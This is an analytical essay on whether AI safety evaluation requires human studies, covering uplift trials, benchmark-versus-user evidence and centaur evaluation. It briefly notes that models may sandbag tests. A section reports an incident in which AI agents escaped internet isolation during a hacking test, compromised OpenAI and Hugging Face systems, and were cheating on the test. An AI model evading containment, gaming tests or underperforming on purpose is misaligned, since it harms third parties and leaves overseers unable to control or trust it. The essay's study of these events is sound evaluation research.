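# Whether AI safety evaluation needs human studies: the case for and against

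## What a human study is, and what it would mean to call one necessary

AI safety evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what harm it could do and whether the safeguards against that harm work. Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish results in documents called system cards. Legislators have begun to require them. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU's AI Act, which mandates evaluations of the most capable models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, which require developers to report theirs publicly.

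In most AI safety tests, a program feeds the model questions and scores its answers, specialists attack the model, or raters grade its output. Nobody uses the system for a task of their own. In a human study, people use the system or encounter its output, and researchers measure the effect on what those people do, believe or feel. Researchers disagree about whether safety claims need such studies, partly because "necessary" can mean several requirements of very different strength.

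### Ways of testing a system

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare scores across models. Safety benchmarks cover truthfulness, toxicity, bias and how consistently a model refuses dangerous requests, among other things. An automated agent task gives the model a goal and tools, such as a command line, and checks whether the model reaches the goal over many steps. No user takes part in either, so both are model-only tests.

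Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt, by human testers or by other programs, to make a system produce harmful output or behaviour. It shows the worst that a determined tester can draw out. The glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that this does not estimate what a typical user would experience. In expert rating, specialists grade the model's answers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Google, which checked for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk by asking domain experts to judge whether two of its Gemini systems could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions.

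Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body, explained in February 2024 how it combined such methods. Automated assessments come first. They are broad but shallow, and AISI's red-teamers use them to decide where to look. Human uplift evaluations then assess how bad actors might use a system for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. Looking back on its first year, AISI wrote that no single test is enough, and described its uplift studies as experiments with "representative users" such as novices or computer science undergraduates.

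People in the industry call all of this "evals", but the word most often refers to benchmarks. A developer who reports that a model passed its evals is therefore usually not reporting any findings about people.

### People as judges and people as subjects

Plenty of AI research involves people without studying them. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which about 9% of papers at two leading computer science conferences between 2021 and 2023 used human data. But in much of this work, people supply labels. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as the field's most established use of human participants. This method trains a model on people's preferences between answers, and the paper notes that it treats the person as a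 training signal.

Whether a person is a judge or a subject depends on what the data describe. A biologist who marks an answer as accurate is a judge, because the mark describes the answer. Ideally, another biologist would give the same mark. When a biologist tries to complete a task with the model's help, the result describes the biologist and the model together, so the biologist is a subject, and differences between biologists are part of the finding.

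Red-teaming is hard to classify because red-teamers use the system, sometimes for hours, and their success depends on their skill. But Vaccaro and colleagues observe that the exercise normally ends once harmful content appears. Nobody measures what the tester could do with that content, and reports rarely compare the result with what the same person could have managed with a web search. An exercise that included both the measurement and the comparison would be a human study.

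The number of conversational turns does not determine whether an evaluation is a human study. Ibrahim and colleagues separate static evaluations, which look at fixed inputs and outputs, from interactive ones, which follow an exchange over many turns. An experiment in which people read one AI-written message and then report their opinions is static in their sense, but it is a human study because it measures an effect on the readers. A long conversation between the system and a simulated user (a language model playing a person) is interactive but has no human subject.

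### Arms and comparison groups

The standard design for measuring such an effect is the randomized controlled trial, or RCT. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, known as arms. One arm attempts a task with the AI system, and a comparison group attempts the same task without it. If participants chose their own arm, the more motivated or skilled ones might pick the AI, and researchers could not separate its effect from that of motivation or skill. Random assignment removes such differences on average. Testing the same people before and after they get the AI is a poor substitute, because people also improve with practice. Researchers cannot observe how each participant would have done in the other arm, so they use the comparison group to estimate how the AI arm would have done without the system.

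An uplift study uses this design, or something close to it, to measure how far access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task compared with ordinary tools. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies. Fifteen of the studies were RCTs with at least two arms, six dealt mainly with biology, and their sizes ran from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Paskov and colleagues call the name a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. The *Principles and Guidelines* avoids it for the same reason and prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero. It also warns that organisations use "uplift" inconsistently. OpenAI, for example, rarely uses the word and has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another.

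The meaning of the result depends on whether the study measures the effect of offering people the AI or the effect of using it. These differ because some participants who get access will barely use it. A regulator thinking about the general public may want the effect of the offer, while someone worried about a determined attacker will care more about the effect of use. It also depends on what the comparison group may use. "People alone" in an uplift study means people with a search engine, documentation and whatever else they would normally have. If they lack those, the AI will look more dangerous than it is.

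That comparison group is getting harder to fill. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post from 2026, cites a survey by the evaluation organisation METR in which 30% to 50% of software developers said they were holding back some tasks from a study because they did not want to do them without AI. The post proposes comparing people who use the current generation of models with people who use the next. Such a study would measure what a new release adds, but not the total difference AI makes compared with having no AI, which is what matters for some safety questions.

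Human studies include more than RCTs. Bo and colleagues count interviews, surveys and fieldwork as human research, and Ibrahim and colleagues describe work that paired millions of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the users. Such studies can reveal patterns that a laboratory task would miss, but they are much weaker evidence that the AI caused those patterns.

### Three conditions and two ratios

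Vaccaro and colleagues ask for three conditions as a minimum: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI, all on the same task. From the results they compute an uplift ratio and a synergy ratio:

U = (people with AI) / (people alone)

S = (people with AI) / (the better of people alone and AI alone)

A U of 1 means people did equally well with and without the AI, and a U of 5 means they did five times as well with it. An S above 1 means people and the AI did better together than either did alone.

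In an invented example, people alone succeed at a task in 10% of cases, the AI alone in 60%, and people with the AI in 25%. Then U is 25/10, or 2.5, and S is 25/60, or about 0.42. People are two and a half times as likely to succeed with the AI as without it, but they still do far worse than the AI does alone. They may ask it the wrong questions or distrust a correct answer.

The AI's own score of 60% does not determine either ratio. If people with the AI succeeded in 5% of cases, U would be 0.5, meaning that the AI hindered them. If they succeeded in 70%, U would be 7 and S about 1.17. The AI's benchmark score would be 60% in both cases, just as it is when people with the AI succeed in 25%. That score is still relevant to safety. If a user can hand the whole task to the AI, its unaided score may be the better guide to the danger, and the 25% partly reflects participants who had not learned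 to hand the task over. For a task with hands-on steps, such as growing cells in a laboratory, a chatbot alone scores zero, so S equals U.

The ratios also have weaknesses. A rise from 10% to 25% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.25% both give U = 2.5, though the number of additional successes differs a hundredfold, so readers also need the underlying rates. When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the system has enabled people to do a harmful thing they could not do without it, and they want it to receive the highest scrutiny. But in a small study, an infinite U may arise by chance. A comparison group of ten people with a true success rate of 10% will have no successes about 35% of the time.

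U is also specific to the group of people, the system, and the task studied. Vaccaro and colleagues list several factors that could change it, including training in using the model, the tools around the model, and repeated sessions in which users learn. They recommend that researchers vary these factors deliberately where they can.

### Validity and power

A ratio is only as reliable as the study that produced it, and researchers classify the ways a study can mislead by the type of validity each one undermines.

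Construct validity is the extent to which a study measures what it claims to measure. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they substitute a safe task, called a proxy. Construct validity is in doubt if the proxy requires different skills from the dangerous task. Internal validity is the extent to which the AI alone caused the difference between the groups. Participants in the comparison group undermine internal validity if they secretly use a chatbot. External validity is the extent to which the result holds for other people, tasks and models. For example, a sound result from undergraduates using last year's model may not hold for trained chemists using this year's.

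Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With ten people in each arm, the invented example yields on average one success without the AI and two or three with it. Even if the AI made no difference, the AI group would come out ahead by two or more successes about one time in eight by chance. A finding of "no significant uplift" from a study this small does not show that the system is safe.

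### Four things "necessary" can mean

The most basic claim is that conclusions about people cannot be justified without a human study. Examples are the conclusions that a model makes novices better at a dangerous task, or that a companion chatbot makes its users more dependent. Model-only tests can settle many other safety questions, such as whether a model answers a given question or whether an agent working alone deletes files that it should have left intact. A developer can also meet this requirement by claiming less. A developer who reports only that a model refused 98% of a set of prompts does not need a human study, but would need one to conclude that the model therefore gives attackers no real help, because that is a claim about people.

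A much stronger demand is that developers run a human study before every release. Even Vaccaro and colleagues, who want developers to measure uplift before deployment, would limit rigorous human studies to the highest-priority scenarios, and they warn that repeating a full study too often could halt development. The EU's code of practice for AI providers does not seem to require a human study before every release either. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code lists human uplift studies, benchmarks and red-teaming as examples of how a provider might evaluate a risk.

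If a study is to decide a release, it has to give something close to a yes or a no. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than a false alarm. After a trial of its protocol with volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concluded instead that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, since regulators and designers do not currently use the results for a "go/no-go" decision. It found a rich description of how the AI changes people's behaviour more useful. That is reasonable when no decision depends on a single study, but it would be a poor basis for requiring a study before each release.

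A middle position is that researchers must run human studies periodically to check the cheaper tests that everyone relies on day to day. Vaccaro and colleagues propose forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and running human trials only as spot checks or when the forecast crosses a threshold. For psychological harm, Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that once experiments have tied a pattern in a model's language to an effect on people, testers can look for the pattern automatically. In both proposals, the cheaper test is evidence about effects on people only because an earlier human study linked its results to those effects, and that link may weaken as models and users change.

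The mildest claim is that reviewers, funders and regulators should accept a sound human study as safety evidence when someone offers one. One of the 17 researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed complained that the field has not matured enough for human studies to be "accepted as a necessary component of evaluation". The 93 researchers in their accompanying survey valued human research more than they practised it. The team recruited largely at one AI safety and ethics conference, and people hostile to such methods were probably less likely to volunteer for an interview. Bo and colleagues also worry about "human-washing", the superficial use of participants to make a claim look valid, and they expect more of it if institutions mandate human research before researchers know how to do it well. This is an argument against requiring a human study for each release, but hardly one against accepting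 such studies as evidence, since a reviewer who accepts them in principle can still reject a bad one.

Each argument for or against human studies affects some of these claims more than others. Evidence that model-only scores mispredict what users achieve supports the claim about inference and gives a reason for periodic checks, but it doesn't settle whether any particular release should wait for a study. Cost and delay are strong objections to requiring a study before every release, but they hardly affect the claim about inference, because a conclusion still needs evidence even when that evidence is expensive. Unreliability would weaken the most claims, because a study too noisy to trust cannot support a conclusion about users or calibrate a cheaper test, and a regulator would be right to give it little weight.

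## The argument that harm depends on what people do with a system

People who say that some safety conclusions require a human study usually start from what those conclusions are about. Written out in steps, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A claim that an AI system is safe or dangerous is a claim about harm in the world.
2. Many harms occur only if a person responds to the system in a certain way, for instance by following its instructions, believing it or coming to depend on it.
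3. A model-only test does not measure that response.
4. A safety claim about such a harm therefore needs evidence about people.
5. So it needs a new human study.

The first four steps hold if they are narrowed somewhat. The fifth does not follow from them, though it is true in many cases.

This argument predates the current dispute. In *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet*, Longpre, Biderman and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 250 tools and resources for AI developers and complained that most safety evaluation scored model outputs on synthetic benchmarks. They recommended evaluating whole systems in the settings where people use them, using methods that include human-interaction studies.

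### The person between the output and the harm

The argument applies only to claims about effects, and not all safety claims are about effects. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a test for illegal content is finished once the tester has classified the output. The law forbids the content itself, so nobody has to show that it harmed a particular reader.

Many harms depend on what a person decides to do with a model's output. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish misuse, unintended harm to the user and unintended harm to someone else, and give an example of each. An attacker uses a model to plan a biological attack. A lonely or distressed user relies on an empathetic chatbot for mental health support and puts off seeing a professional. A manager trusts a biased assessment and unfairly rejects a job applicant. The same outputs could have done no harm if the attacker had botched the plan, the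 chatbot's user had booked the appointment anyway, and the manager had overruled the assessment.

Ibrahim and colleagues find three faults in how developers currently test for such harms. One is that most tests cover only a single exchange. A slight bias matters little in one answer, but it can shape the decisions of someone who consults the system about every hire. Some behaviours, such as a model claiming to have humanlike desires, also appear only after a few turns of conversation.

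The tests also wrongly assume that all users are alike. Researchers or online crowdworkers write the prompts, while real users differ in expertise, dialect and state of mind. Models also respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. Ibrahim and colleagues cite studies in which models varied their refusals of dangerous requests according to the user's apparent identity, and gave more toxic responses to African American English than to Standard American English.

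The remaining fault is that the tests measure what a model can do but not how it affects people. A tester can confirm that a passage contains manipulative language without learning whether the passage changes anyone's decision.

Testers can address two of these faults without human subjects. They can run longer automated conversations instead of single exchanges, and they can at least partly correct the assumption of a universal user by writing prompts in many dialects and from many points of view. But extra prompts cannot show how a passage affects its readers, so the argument for human studies depends mainly on the objection that evaluations confuse capability with impact.

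Ibrahim and colleagues ask researchers to trace a causal path from a property of the model, to a behaviour it produces, to the effect of that behaviour on the user. For instance, a developer might train a model to be warm, the model might then tell users that it missed them, and some users might begin to see less of their friends. Researchers can use the path to decide which behaviour to vary in an experiment and which effects to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues list psychological effects, such as changed beliefs or feelings; behavioural effects, during the conversation and afterwards; and the quality of whatever the person and the model produced together. Researchers can measure some of these with established questionnaires and record others directly, such as how accurately a participant completes a task.

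A model-only test can measure very well how a system's properties influence its behaviour. It gives no information about the effects of that behaviour unless someone has already studied those effects in people.

### The comparison with ordinary tools

Evidence about misuse usually comes from benchmarks, expert ratings and red-teaming. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise these methods on several grounds. The criticism most relevant to the need for human subjects is that the methods don't compare AI systems with ordinary tools.

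One criticism of benchmarks is that models can "sandbag", or deliberately underperform during a test. Research also shows that scores on safety benchmarks tend to rise as models become generally more capable, which lets a developer present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. Expert raters have biases and gaps in their knowledge, and even biosecurity specialists disagree about how much danger AI adds. Red-teaming often happens in private, and developers publish summaries too short for anyone to repeat the work.

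These criticisms are fair, but human studies would not solve most of the problems. A model that hides an ability from a benchmark might also hide it from participants in a trial. Human studies are not necessarily more open, either. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate nine public evaluations of how language models affect people's performance on harmful tasks. Four give no sample size, and only one released its data.

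The lack of a comparison with what the same person could do with a web search is a separate issue. AI companies have framed their own commitments as such comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, meaning assistance beyond what the novices would have managed without the models.

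Suppose a model correctly answers 45 of 50 questions about handling a pathogen. The model may add little except speed if a standard textbook contains the same 45 answers, but it may add a great deal if the textbook contains only ten of them. A tester could check the textbook in an afternoon without recruiting anyone, which would be an improvement on reporting the score alone. But this check would compare only the information available to people, who often fail to find or understand it. The model might help mainly by explaining the textbook's answers to someone who could not follow them, and researchers have to observe people attempting the task to measure that effect.

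### From evidence about people to a new study

Even if harm depends on what people do with a system, researchers don't need to run a new human study for every evaluation. Evidence about people can also come from earlier experiments, records of how people use a system, or ordinary knowledge of human behaviour. For example, researchers can conclude without a trial that a model that produces gibberish about chemistry will not help chemists. This conclusion relies on the belief that gibberish helps nobody, but that belief is so secure that testing it would waste money.

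The harder cases lie between a model that produces gibberish and one unlike any that people have used before. An earlier study of a chatbot is probably still good evidence after a small change that leaves its answers much the same. The study covers much less of what matters if the developer adds a voice, a memory of past conversations and a teenage audience. Anyone who relies on it then has to assume that the same behaviour would have the same effect on the new users and in the new kind of conversation.

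Vaccaro and colleagues' plan to forecast uplift from benchmark scores shows how much human evidence such a shortcut can require. They propose an equation of the form

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight for how much a change in that score changes uplift. Researchers would estimate the weights from past human studies and then apply them to new models. But the evaluations in Vaccaro and colleagues' own table yield only nine ratios, from five evaluations with different tasks and scoring methods. Nobody could estimate several weights from those with any confidence. The forecast might eventually spare developers many human studies, but researchers would have to run a good number of them first.

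The argument therefore supports requiring evidence about people for safety claims about harms that depend on how people respond to a system. It supports requiring a new human study when existing evidence does not cover the people, task and system in question. How often a new study is needed depends partly on the size of the measured gaps between models' own scores and what users achieve with them.

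It is reasonable to worry that this is too lenient on developers, since a company in a hurry can always say that the existing evidence is close enough. That worry concerns who should have to prove what. A reviewer can ask the developer to name the earlier study and explain why its participants and tasks resemble the ones that matter now. If the developer cannot name one, its claim about people rests only on intuition.

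### An argument about the direction of AI development

A second argument for including people in AI evaluations concerns the kind of systems developers build, and has little to do with whether safety claims are true. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue that benchmarks direct research, so testing AI without people encourages developers to build systems that replace people. On the project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, Haupt says, "We self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily." The paper proposes "centaur evaluations", in which a human and an AI solve a task jointly.

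The page also gives a formula for the joint result, which borrows from the way economists describe a factory's output:

Y = f(K, L)

In the formula Y = f(K, L), Y is the performance of the human and the AI together, K is the amount of input text or computing power the model can use, and L is the number of minutes of human time. When K is zero, the formula describes people alone, and when L is zero, it describes the AI alone. The slope ∂f/∂L is the gain from one more minute of human time. For some tasks this slope may be zero or negative, which could be awkward for the project, because an employer who learned that people add nothing to a task would have a reason to remove them from it.

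Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They observe that machine learning researchers tend to consider a problem solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline. They fear that this convention pushes developers towards substitutes for human labour, which could widen inequality and eventually leave humanity disempowered. They want tests that reward a system for asking good questions, expressing uncertainty and helping its user learn.

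For a first test, Kulveit and colleagues suggest using real problems from open-source software projects. Some participants would work alone and others with an AI, either in real time or by passing work back and forth, and the AI would also attempt the problems by itself. Researchers would record how many problems each group solved and how long that took. They would also count how often participants were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions, and test participants without the AI before and after the session to see whether they had learned anything. Kulveit and colleagues would still test the AI alone, which they say answers "a different question", and would reserve tests with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment.

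This argument depends on two empirical claims. The first is that being good at a task differs from being good at helping someone else with it, since otherwise a benchmark for one would also measure the other. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that they do differ. Across seven work tasks, models either produced a piece of work directly or wrote guidance for a weaker model that then produced it. The two rankings were only modestly correlated, and the model that did best on its own was not the best at helping on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no guidance than with guidance from any of the others. But the guidance went to a language model rather than a person, and a panel of language models judged the results, so people might respond to the same guidance quite differently.

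The evidence is thinner for the other claim, that benchmarks change what developers build. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that economists usually explain the direction of technical change by prices or policy and seldom look at leaderboards. They also cite Anthropic's estimate that 52% of the tasks people do with its models augment human work, up from 47% in 2025. If benchmarks for stand-alone performance were the main influence on the industry, one might have expected that share to fall. But the estimate comes from an automated classifier, and a change of five percentage points could have many causes.

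An economist could accept the whole case for centaur evaluations and still think that benchmarks measure danger well. The economist would want to change what developers compete on, and might accept simulated workers in place of human participants if they created the same incentive. A biosecurity official could have no objection to automation but demand human studies before believing any claim about novices.

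The two programmes may even conflict. Kulveit and colleagues would give a high score to a system that works out what its user does not know, adapts to that user and recovers from misunderstandings. In an uplift study of a dangerous task, the same abilities would be a cause for concern. Developers who compete to build better partners for novices may also make their systems more useful to malicious novices, unless their safeguards improve at the same rate.

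### Harms that need no user

Both arguments concern people who work with a system or respond to it, but some AI systems can do damage without anyone doing either. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that a self-driving car needs robust testing on its own. If the car hits a pedestrian, the injury does not depend on how anyone interpreted the car's output.

A more striking example came in July 2026, when OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability, with controls intended to isolate the models from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls, communicated through unauthorised channels, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that a main cause was that the agents tried to cheat on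 the test by finding solutions elsewhere. It described the incident as evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

OpenAI has a stake in how the incident is described, but outsiders examined it too. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They also describe a several-day hack that the agents coordinated among themselves.

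An uplift study would not have predicted the break-in. No user asked for it, so researchers had no user whose performance they could compare with and without the AI. More useful evidence would have shown what agents do when they cannot solve a task, and whether the barriers around them hold. Testers can collect that evidence without users, and they have good reason to do so more carefully than before, since this incident began inside a model-only test.

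Defenders of human studies can reply that people still mattered, as overseers. OpenAI reports that one of its teams noticed some of the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant it was. Studies of human oversight could help to show whether staff recognise such signs and act on them. But this reply is about stopping the harm rather than what caused it, since better overseers might have ended the intrusion sooner but no user's response was needed for it to happen.

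The incident limits the scope of the argument but doesn't refute it, because the argument covered only harms that depend on how people respond to a system. But a developer could run excellent human studies and still know very little about what its agents might do unattended. If agents take over more work from people, harms that involve no user will probably make up a larger share of what safety evaluators need to consider.

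### The worst case

Capable agents also complicate the argument even when a person is using the system. If a system can carry out a dangerous task from beginning to end, an attacker who gets past its safeguards only has to ask it to. A study in which ordinary people had trouble using the system would then offer little reassurance.

Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish the worst-case uplift of a determined bad actor from the average improvement of a typical user. A human study that reports an average can miss the worst case. In the earlier invented task, people alone succeed 10% of the time and the AI alone 60%. Suppose that 95% of users use the AI badly and gain nothing from it, while the other 5% hand over the whole task and succeed 60% of the time. The average success rate with the AI is then 12.5%, an uplift ratio of 1.25, which looks fairly harmless. A study with 30 people in its AI arm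 would have about a one in five chance of including nobody who hands the task over. Real attackers are not a random sample of users, and they can practise, share advice and try again.

This is a strong objection to treating a low average score as proof of safety. It also supports including the AI-alone condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, because if the system scores high on its own, participants may be underusing it.

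The worst-case argument applies only if the system can do the whole task, and most model-only tests do not establish that. They cover a set of questions or a few steps, and someone still has to connect the steps and correct the mistakes. In biology, someone also has to do the physical work. The worst-case argument is therefore most convincing for tasks done entirely on computers, such as some kinds of hacking.

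Even if a system can do everything, its score alone does not show how much danger it adds. A system with a 60% success rate adds little risk from attackers who already manage 60% with ordinary tools, but a great deal if it gives the same ability to thousands of people who could previously do nothing. To tell these situations apart, an evaluator needs to know how well people do without the system. An earlier study might supply that figure, so this reply is a stronger argument for evidence about people than for a new trial.

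The worst-case argument also holds only when the AI succeeds on its own. That success is a warning sign, but an AI that fails alone may still be dangerous, because a person may be able to supply exactly the step it cannot do. Kulveit and colleagues write of misuse that looking only at the AI "would greatly underestimate the risks". This is too general, since an unskilled user can also do worse with a system than the system does by itself. Still, if a model fails a dangerous task on its own, its developer cannot yet claim that it gives attackers no serious help, because capable people might succeed with it.

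Researchers can bring a human study closer to the worst case by recruiting skilled participants, teaching them to delegate work to the system, giving them better tools and reporting the best results alongside the average. A regulator would learn far more about determined attackers from such a study than from a trial with untrained undergraduates. But the participants would still be law-abiding volunteers with limited time, and few are likely to be as persistent as those attackers.

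## Whether tests of the model alone predict results with users

A model-only test could predict results with users in two ways. Its score could match users' success rate, so that people using a model that scores 90% also succeed about 90% of the time. Or it could only rank systems correctly, so that people do better with a higher-scoring model even if they never reach its score. A developer who wants to skip a human study needs at least the correct ranking, and for most safety claims also needs some idea of users' success rate. Researchers have looked for both kinds of prediction in medicine, programming and office work, where participants can attempt the real task or something close to it.

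### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether large language models (LLMs) help people decide what to do about symptoms. Each of 1,298 UK adults played the patient in one or two of ten invented scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

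The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and ran a version in which a language model played the patient.

| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
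|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The models almost always named a relevant condition when tested alone. But people with chatbots chose the right action only about as often as the control group, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

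Bean and colleagues found failures at two points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, apparently because users had not told them enough. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the team read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when a model had named a relevant condition, users often left it out of their answers. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with about 39% of those users wrote down, so users could barely pick out the correct ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

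A standard benchmark would not have predicted this. The team tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, and the models mostly reached the 60% pass mark. But their scores on a topic were largely unrelated to how well people did in the matching scenario. In several cases, a benchmark score above 80% went with user accuracy below 20%. The simulated patients also predicted real users' results poorly. They did better than real people and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

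The size of the gap is uncertain for several reasons. The models date from 2024, and the participants had no real symptoms to worry about. The team added the model-only tests after it had registered its plan for the human study. The scoring also favours long lists, since an answer needs only one relevant condition to count as correct, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Some of the difference between 95% and 34.5% may therefore come from participants listing fewer conditions than the models did. But the comparison with the control group is more worrying, and it doesn't depend on the models' own scores.

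### Experienced programmers and their forecasts

METR's trial of software developers tested a different way of predicting AI's usefulness, which is to ask people with relevant expertise. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

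Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. Economists whom METR asked predicted 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2% to 40%. Afterwards the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, and so presumably used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge their maintainers had. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

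The trial had no AI-alone condition, so it did not test a benchmark directly. Its results do count against relying on experts' predictions of how useful a system will be, or on users' own reports of how useful it was. Preliminary work on several of the same projects hints at why coding benchmarks might mislead. Agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet without a person often got the core of a task right, but left out documentation and tests or broke the project's style rules. Much of that work would pass a benchmark that only runs the code, but a developer would still have to finish it.

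These results come from the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better systems might well speed up the same developers. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, and METR has redesigned the experiment. The 19% figure is therefore not an estimate of how current tools affect developers. But the developers' beliefs about the effect didn't match what happened, and that is still a good reason to measure it.

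### Where better models did help

Most other trials of coding assistants have reported gains. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments in which AI sped up programmers by 21% and 56% on tasks set by researchers, and field studies in which measures of output rose by 14% to 51%. Anyone who predicted from benchmark scores that AI would help programmers would have been right in those cases. Becker and colleagues doubt how much such trials show, because one used a very simple web server as its task, and because people can produce more code or more separate changes without getting more done. These are fair doubts, but they are about human studies, which can be as misleading as a benchmark if the task is badly chosen.

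A more direct test of prediction needs many models of different quality. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work without AI or with one of 13 language models. The tasks were realistic, such as revising a financial report or analysing an experiment, and took about 26 minutes on average. Experienced professionals graded the work on a seven-point scale, and participants who scored 5 or more doubled their $15 pay.

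Users completed tasks faster with better models. Each year of model progress, measured by release date, cut the time per task by about 8%. The figure was nearly 11% a year on analytical and writing tasks, but on tasks that required several steps with outside software, Merali could not distinguish the improvement from zero. Release date is only a rough stand-in for a test score. When Merali instead used the computing power used to train each model, a tenfold increase was associated with a 6% reduction in time per task, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

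Tests of the models alone did not predict the quality of people's work with AI on the analytical and writing tasks. The models' own answers improved by about half a grade for each tenfold increase in computing power, and the best averaged more than 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had. The ratio U was therefore about 1.2 throughout, while the ratio S fell from about 1.2 with the weakest models, whose drafts people improved, to about 0.7 with the strongest, whose drafts people made worse.

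Merali's explanation is that people can improve only on work that is not much better than their own. The rules may also have contributed. Participants earned nothing for a grade of 0 or 1, which graders typically gave to answers that ignored the instructions or showed signs of "bot usage", so anyone who knew this had a reason to rewrite a good answer. The chatbots also handled only text and had few tools, and workers might have interfered less if they could have let an agent produce the finished document.

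A large study outside the laboratory has also tested whether benchmark scores predict results with users. In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2% on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, against 80.0% for Fable 5. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 of those users on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were merged within seven days.

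Access to Fable 5 raised that share by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five other model upgrades in 2026, the share fell by 0.9 points, and that interval also included zero. Developers who upgraded did not merge significantly more changes per week either.

This is weaker evidence against benchmarks than the title suggests. Developers were already merging well over 90% of their pull requests, so a better model could not raise the figure much. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, the developers who opened them had merged 95% themselves, which shows that they considered the work finished but is little evidence of its quality. Hua checked some outcomes that had more room to change, such as merging within an hour, and those didn't change either. But Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. If that is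 right, the benchmark may correctly measure an ability that these users didn't need. People who attempt harder tasks, including attackers, could still benefit from the better model.

Hua also cites a study with the opposite result, in which contributions to open-source Python packages rose after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot switched to a newer model in June 2022. That study compared projects rather than individual developers, so other changes in the projects could explain part of the rise. But the older model was weak enough at the time to leave room for improvement.

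### From a clinician's decision to a patient's health

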